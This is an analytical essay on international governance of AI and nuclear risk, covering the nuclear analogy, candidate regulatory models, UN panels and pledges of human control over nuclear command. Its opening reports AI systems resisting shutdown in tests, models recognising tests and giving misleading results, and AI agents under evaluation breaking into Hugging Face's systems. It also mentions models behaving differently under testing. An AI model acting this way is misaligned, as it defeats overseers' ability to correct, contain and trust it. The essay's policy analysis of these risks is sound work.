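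In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, reported that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also warned that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

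Afina and Lewis called many of these concerns "hypothetical". After the intrusion, that word no longer fits the claim that AI agents can act against their instructions and do damage outside the laboratory. But one intrusion is far from proof that AI threatens humanity. People stopped the agents, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control.

The nuclear side of their comparison also needs a qualification. Governments founded the IAEA because Hiroshima had proved that one bomb could destroy a city, and because they feared something worse. The climate models that suggested a nuclear war might threaten people everywhere came long afterwards, in the 1980s. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which proof may arrive too late to be useful, and this weakens any argument for waiting for hard evidence.

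### What is left of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being much alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states. Others use the history as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A plan that locks in one country's advantage in AI may fail in the same way. The history also shows that serious people once considered radical ideas, which makes it easier to discuss equally ambitious ones for AI.

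This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not justify copying the IAEA. Hatz considers it useful in itself to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and by that standard Afina and Lewis used the analogy well. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, accepts that the nuclear model does not transfer but still wants nuclear specialists involved, because they know how rivals build norms.

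### The models Afina and Lewis prefer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a company test a new drug in stages and approves its sale only after reviewing the results. Afina and Lewis wanted something similar for AI products, with gradual release, audits and assessment of both direct and indirect risks. The UN panel's findings support them. It reports that developers largely design their own safety tests, and that AI lacks the standardised independent assessment found in the drug and aircraft industries. But the Hugging Face intrusion happened during testing, so a regulator that looked only at commercial release would have missed it. The FDA also oversees clinical trials, and an AI regulator would need comparable powers over tests inside companies. Even then, the regulator would be a national body and could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

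The EU's reference laboratory for genetically modified food and feed checks the methods that other laboratories use to detect modified ingredients. A counterpart for AI could validate safety tests so that regulators in different countries got comparable results. This would be difficult because an AI model, unlike modified maize, may behave differently when it is being tested.

Afina and Lewis suggest rules on gene editing and embryo research mainly as a subject for study, because countries with very different cultures have tried to regulate the same changing technology. Many of these countries forbid scientists to grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Such a rule restricts an activity and relies on licences and professional discipline, so nobody has to track a material. It works less well against a government that wants to break it in secret.

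They also liked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose members revise the binding rules on radio frequencies at regular conferences. They thought this would suit a fast-changing technology. Seven years earlier, Livingstone and Lewis had judged the ITU too slow to keep up with cyberattackers. Its radio conferences are normally held every three to four years, and AI has changed greatly in the three and a half years since the article appeared. States also have a selfish reason to obey radio rules, because interference spoils their own signals, whereas a state that breaks an AI agreement might gain an advantage.

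### The UN scientific panel

Afina and Lewis's proposal for an international body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has come closest to being realised. They wanted it to gather evidence, include all interested groups and assist negotiations. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and confirmed its members in February 2026. Others had also called for such a body, so governments were not necessarily following Afina and Lewis.

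The new panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC, whose member states approve its summaries line by line. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review their findings. This lets them work quickly, and they published their brief on the Hugging Face intrusion within months. But no government has endorsed the findings. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy.

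The panel advises and has no power to inspect. Its first report went to a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, and the next annual report is due for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot examine the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

Afina and Lewis did not discuss using AI to decide on a nuclear launch either, and their argument does not rule out limits on it. They object that nobody can contain a general-purpose technology. A rule against letting AI make launch decisions would not require containment, because it would restrict only how nine nuclear-armed governments run their own equipment, and everyone else could keep using the same software. The rule would still be difficult to verify. Inspectors know what to measure in a warhead, but it is far from clear what they would look for in a command centre's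 software, or why any state would let them in.

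## Human control of nuclear weapons and the UN discussions on AI

Lewis bases her case for keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions mainly on history. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), which she wrote at Chatham House with Heather Williams, Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani, examines 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which a state came close to using nuclear weapons. They used declassified documents, testimony and interviews, and treated risk as probability multiplied by consequence, so even a small chance of nuclear use counts as a large risk. They concluded that inadvertent use was more likely than most people had supposed, and that the world had been lucky.

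### Petrov's decision

One of the 13 cases happened at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet command bunker south of Moscow. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors what was happening.

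Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. Ground radar showed nothing. He later admitted he had not been sure. Investigators eventually concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

In their 2018 paper, Unal and Lewis drew on these near misses and warned against handing decisions to machines and against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without question. An officer who trusted the satellites more might have reported an attack that night.

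### What 13 good endings can show

None of the 13 cases ended in a nuclear explosion, and if one had, there might have been nobody left to study it. This makes the record a poor guide to how reliable human judgement is. Thirteen good outcomes are compatible with an unacceptably high failure rate. If each case had carried a one in five chance of disaster, the world would still have had about a 1 in 18 chance of coming through all 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

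The sample is also skewed towards cases in which an officer overruled a faulty computer, because these may become public years later, whereas a computer correctly discarding a faulty reading leaves no incident to report.

People also caused much of the danger. By a rough count, equipment faults started only two of the 13 cases, Petrov's and a failed computer chip at the US air defence command in 1980. About seven months earlier, data from a training exercise got into the same command's live warning system, which then displayed a large Soviet attack. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket launch, but the message never reached the Russian radar crew. Most of the other cases grew out of political crises.

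Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. Part of his reasoning was also simple enough to program, for example as a rule that the system must not report an attack by five missiles until radar confirms it. But somebody would have had to foresee that kind of failure, whereas Petrov could use what he knew about the world to judge an alarm nobody had planned for. The cases therefore support having several independent checks, with people among them, but do not show that people generally judge better than machines.

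Su, Wan and colleagues note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (SIPRI, October 2025) that AI might detect an attack sooner and so give leaders more time. But they also point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a system on, and they cite studies and war games in which language models contributed to escalation. Developers have since replaced the models in those studies, but the shortage of real crises remains. Lewis sits on SIPRI's governing board, but the board disclaims responsibility for the views in the institute's publications, so the report is not evidence of what she thinks.

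### The Scientific Advisory Group

The states that joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) agreed at their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, to set up the Scientific Advisory Group. Researchers at Princeton had proposed such a body in 2019. The member states nominated its experts, and it began work in February 2023 with Lewis and Mian as co-chairs. According to Lewis and Mian, no earlier treaty on nuclear weapons had such a group. Its mandate is to report on relevant science and technology, help member states build expertise, and advise them when they ask, but it cannot carry out inspections.

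The Scientific Advisory Group's first main report (2023) covered nuclear arsenals, the risks and effects of nuclear war, and disarmament. In its update (2025), the group noted that it had found the data insufficient to meaningfully estimate the risk that states would use nuclear weapons in an actual conflict. This is more cautious than the conclusion of *Too Close for Comfort*, but the two are compatible, because near misses can show that a danger is real without showing how large it is. The group also listed new technologies among the factors that change nuclear risk, along with leadership, doctrine and crises.

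The 2025 paper singles out one event on AI, the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The group said the agreement "could prevent some new nuclear risks", a modest claim that does not cover existing risks.

The group gave much more attention to military exercises, arguing that a rival can misread rehearsals for nuclear war and respond, especially during a crisis. It cited several exercises from 2024, including NATO's Steadfast Noon air exercise, a Russian rehearsal of a nuclear counterstrike, and North Korea's firing of four missiles carrying simulated warheads. The group suggested that TPNW members consider proposals for more openness and advance notice, possible limits on exercises, and a moratorium on nuclear exercises at times and in regions of crisis. Advance notice is a confidence-building measure,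 while a limit or a moratorium is arms control.

The group's only source for the claim that exercises raise the risk is *Too Close for Comfort*, so its document repeats Lewis's earlier work and doesn't independently support it. The best-known example among the 13 cases is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, and historians still disagree about how much it alarmed Moscow. The group seems to have recognised that the evidence is thin, since it also proposed research on how exercises affect the risk of inadvertent use.

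Compliance with these proposals would be easier to check than with most ideas about AI, because other states can see bombers take off and missiles fly. A moratorium would be harder to agree on, because governments often hold exercises in a crisis to show that they are ready, and someone would have to decide when a crisis had begun.

### Disarmament verification

The 2025 paper also reviews work on verifying disarmament. An international partnership of more than 25 countries has developed a 14-step model for dismantling warheads. In September 2024 Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States held an exercise to explore monitoring nuclear sites continuously instead of sending inspectors from time to time. VERTIC, the centre Lewis once directed, is helping to set up research hubs in Africa, Central Asia and Latin America so that the expertise does not stay in a few rich countries.

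In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on creating a group of experts on disarmament verification. The advisory group thought TPNW members should say what such experts could do for the treaty. It also pointed to a gap in the treaty, which requires a nuclear-armed state that joins to accept IAEA safeguards but leaves members to settle what counts as the end of a weapons programme.

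### From a recommendation to a UN panel

The group's most visible success is a new UN study of nuclear war, which it recommended in 2023. The General Assembly had last ordered one in 1985, and experts completed it in 1988. Since then, food and energy supplies, trade and finance have become more closely connected across borders, so an old estimate may leave out much of the damage.

Governments' own estimates have gaps too. The advisory group cites a US National Academies committee that had access to some classified material. The committee found that American models of nuclear attacks cover blast, ground shock and some of the harm to people, but leave out political, economic and social effects.

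Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution in 2024, and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. The resulting panel, established in July 2025, has 21 members appointed by the Secretary-General. It is to examine the local, regional and global effects of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades afterwards, including the effects on climate, health and farming. Its report is due in 2027. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a consultation between governments and scientists, prompted by the panel's work, at UN headquarters on 30 April 2026.

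*Too Close for Comfort* distinguishes the probability of nuclear war from its consequences, and the panel will study only the consequences. The panel's findings may strengthen the case for caution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but they will not show how much danger AI adds.

### Two conferences in 2026

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that the systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own.

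The next opportunity was the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. Groups of states without nuclear weapons had raised the risks of AI in papers for the preparatory meetings, but the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). It also failed to agree on any final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and notes that a single regional dispute had also caused each of the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail. The chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, but states still did not agree. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that the divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses remained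 in November.

The first review conference of the TPNW ran from 30 November to 4 December 2026, also in New York. Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. The 75 member states attended, along with 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty and 46 observers. The members warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase the risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons.

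The Scientific Advisory Group had planned a report for this conference, but the member states wrote the declaration. Its wording does not necessarily reflect the views of the group or of Lewis.

The two conferences of 2026 suggest that agreement depends on which states take part rather than on the consensus rule, which Lewis and Thakur had blamed for the paralysis in Geneva in 2004. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the TPNW members also adopted their declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They could agree because the states with most to lose were absent. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a vote that overrode them would not have changed how they run their forces.

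### What a pledge of human control covers

Governments have used the phrase "human control" for several promises, which differ mainly in how much of the process before and after a launch decision people must control.

| Text | What people must control | Does it cover early-warning software? |
|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| French and British policy | Actions critical to informing the decision and carrying it out | Yes, if the software is "critical" |
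| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole | Yes, if warning counts as part of the system |
| TPNW declaration, 2026 | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in command and early-warning systems | Probably |

The difference between the first two rows matters. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data, reports to a president that an attack is almost certainly under way, and recommends a response. The president has six minutes to decide and approves it. This satisfies the US-Chinese statement because a person made the decision. But if the president had no way to question the advice, the system's recommendation largely determined that decision. Automation bias can therefore make the narrow pledge meaningless even if both countries keep it.

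The United States had already adopted the wider wording in its own 2022 nuclear policy, where it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. The statement with China was narrower, which may have been necessary to reach any agreement.

Even the wider wording leaves a lot undefined. Su and colleagues found that states have not said which actions they consider critical or agreed on what control means. In talks on autonomous conventional weapons, Britain has said that the right degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances, while Russia has called it inappropriate to discuss forms and degrees of involvement at all. As of October 2025, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. However, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing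 a human in the decision was "currently impractical", which does not rule it out in the future.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in November 2026 that governments find it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. They may find it easy because leaders rarely want to give up their own authority. If governments promise to do what they would do anyway, the promise doesn't restrain them today, but it can still support a norm that makes it harder to reverse course later.

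Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control. They said, to Su and colleagues' project or in other closed meetings, that demanding it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. That concern helped keep the principle out of a US-led declaration on military AI in 2023. The TPNW members addressed the concern by also calling it imperative to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately. The General Assembly did so with the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

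### How anyone could check

The Assembly's main proposal is that nuclear states publish their policies and voluntarily tell other governments how they carry them out. Parliaments and rivals could then hold a government to what it has said, but the disclosures would not show what happens inside the command centre.

Inspectors cannot verify a pledge of human control by counting equipment, as they could with tanks under the CFE treaty, and a state that opened its command software to a rival would show that rival how to attack it. Even a full inspection would reveal little about the version installed the following week. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards through cooperative agreements. That is right, but outsiders could check some safeguards much more fully than others.

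Physical equipment is the easiest place to start. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, covering any vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, so that states cannot evade it by relabelling their vehicles. An inspector can see whether a bomber has a cockpit, but missiles have no crew, so a ban would have to define autonomy by who orders the launch, which raises the problem of software again. Most states would give up little, since no such system is thought to be in operation, but Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo.

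States could also agree on how their forces behave near one another. Su and colleagues point to the 1972 Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for encounters between the two sides' ships and aircraft. Each side could judge compliance because its own crews were present. Similar rules might keep AI-guided drones away from nuclear forces' submarines or warning radars. Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning sites in 2024 and 2025, and none of the human-control pledges in the table would have prevented that. Ukraine seems unlikely to accept such a rule while Russia is attacking it, so these rules probably suit rivals at peace better than states at war.

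Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than about many other kinds of agreement. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. It also argues that commercial testing standards are already partly public, so states could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The first point may hold for nuclear command, where officials are cautious, but Ukraine has shown how quickly an army can adopt AI when it has to. Public standards would give rivals a common vocabulary but would not reveal where a government had installed a model or how much its officers relied on it.

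Each state's own institutions would therefore do much of the checking. In 2023, members of the US Congress proposed a law to forbid spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems, and auditors could enforce such a ban. In 2022, the United States began reviewing the safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, and Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover failures of AI models.

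A government could also test for automation bias by feeding false alarms to warning crews during drills and recording how often they question what the screen shows. It could tell its rivals about the tests and even invite them to watch one, but they would still have to trust its account of how the crews behave outside drills.
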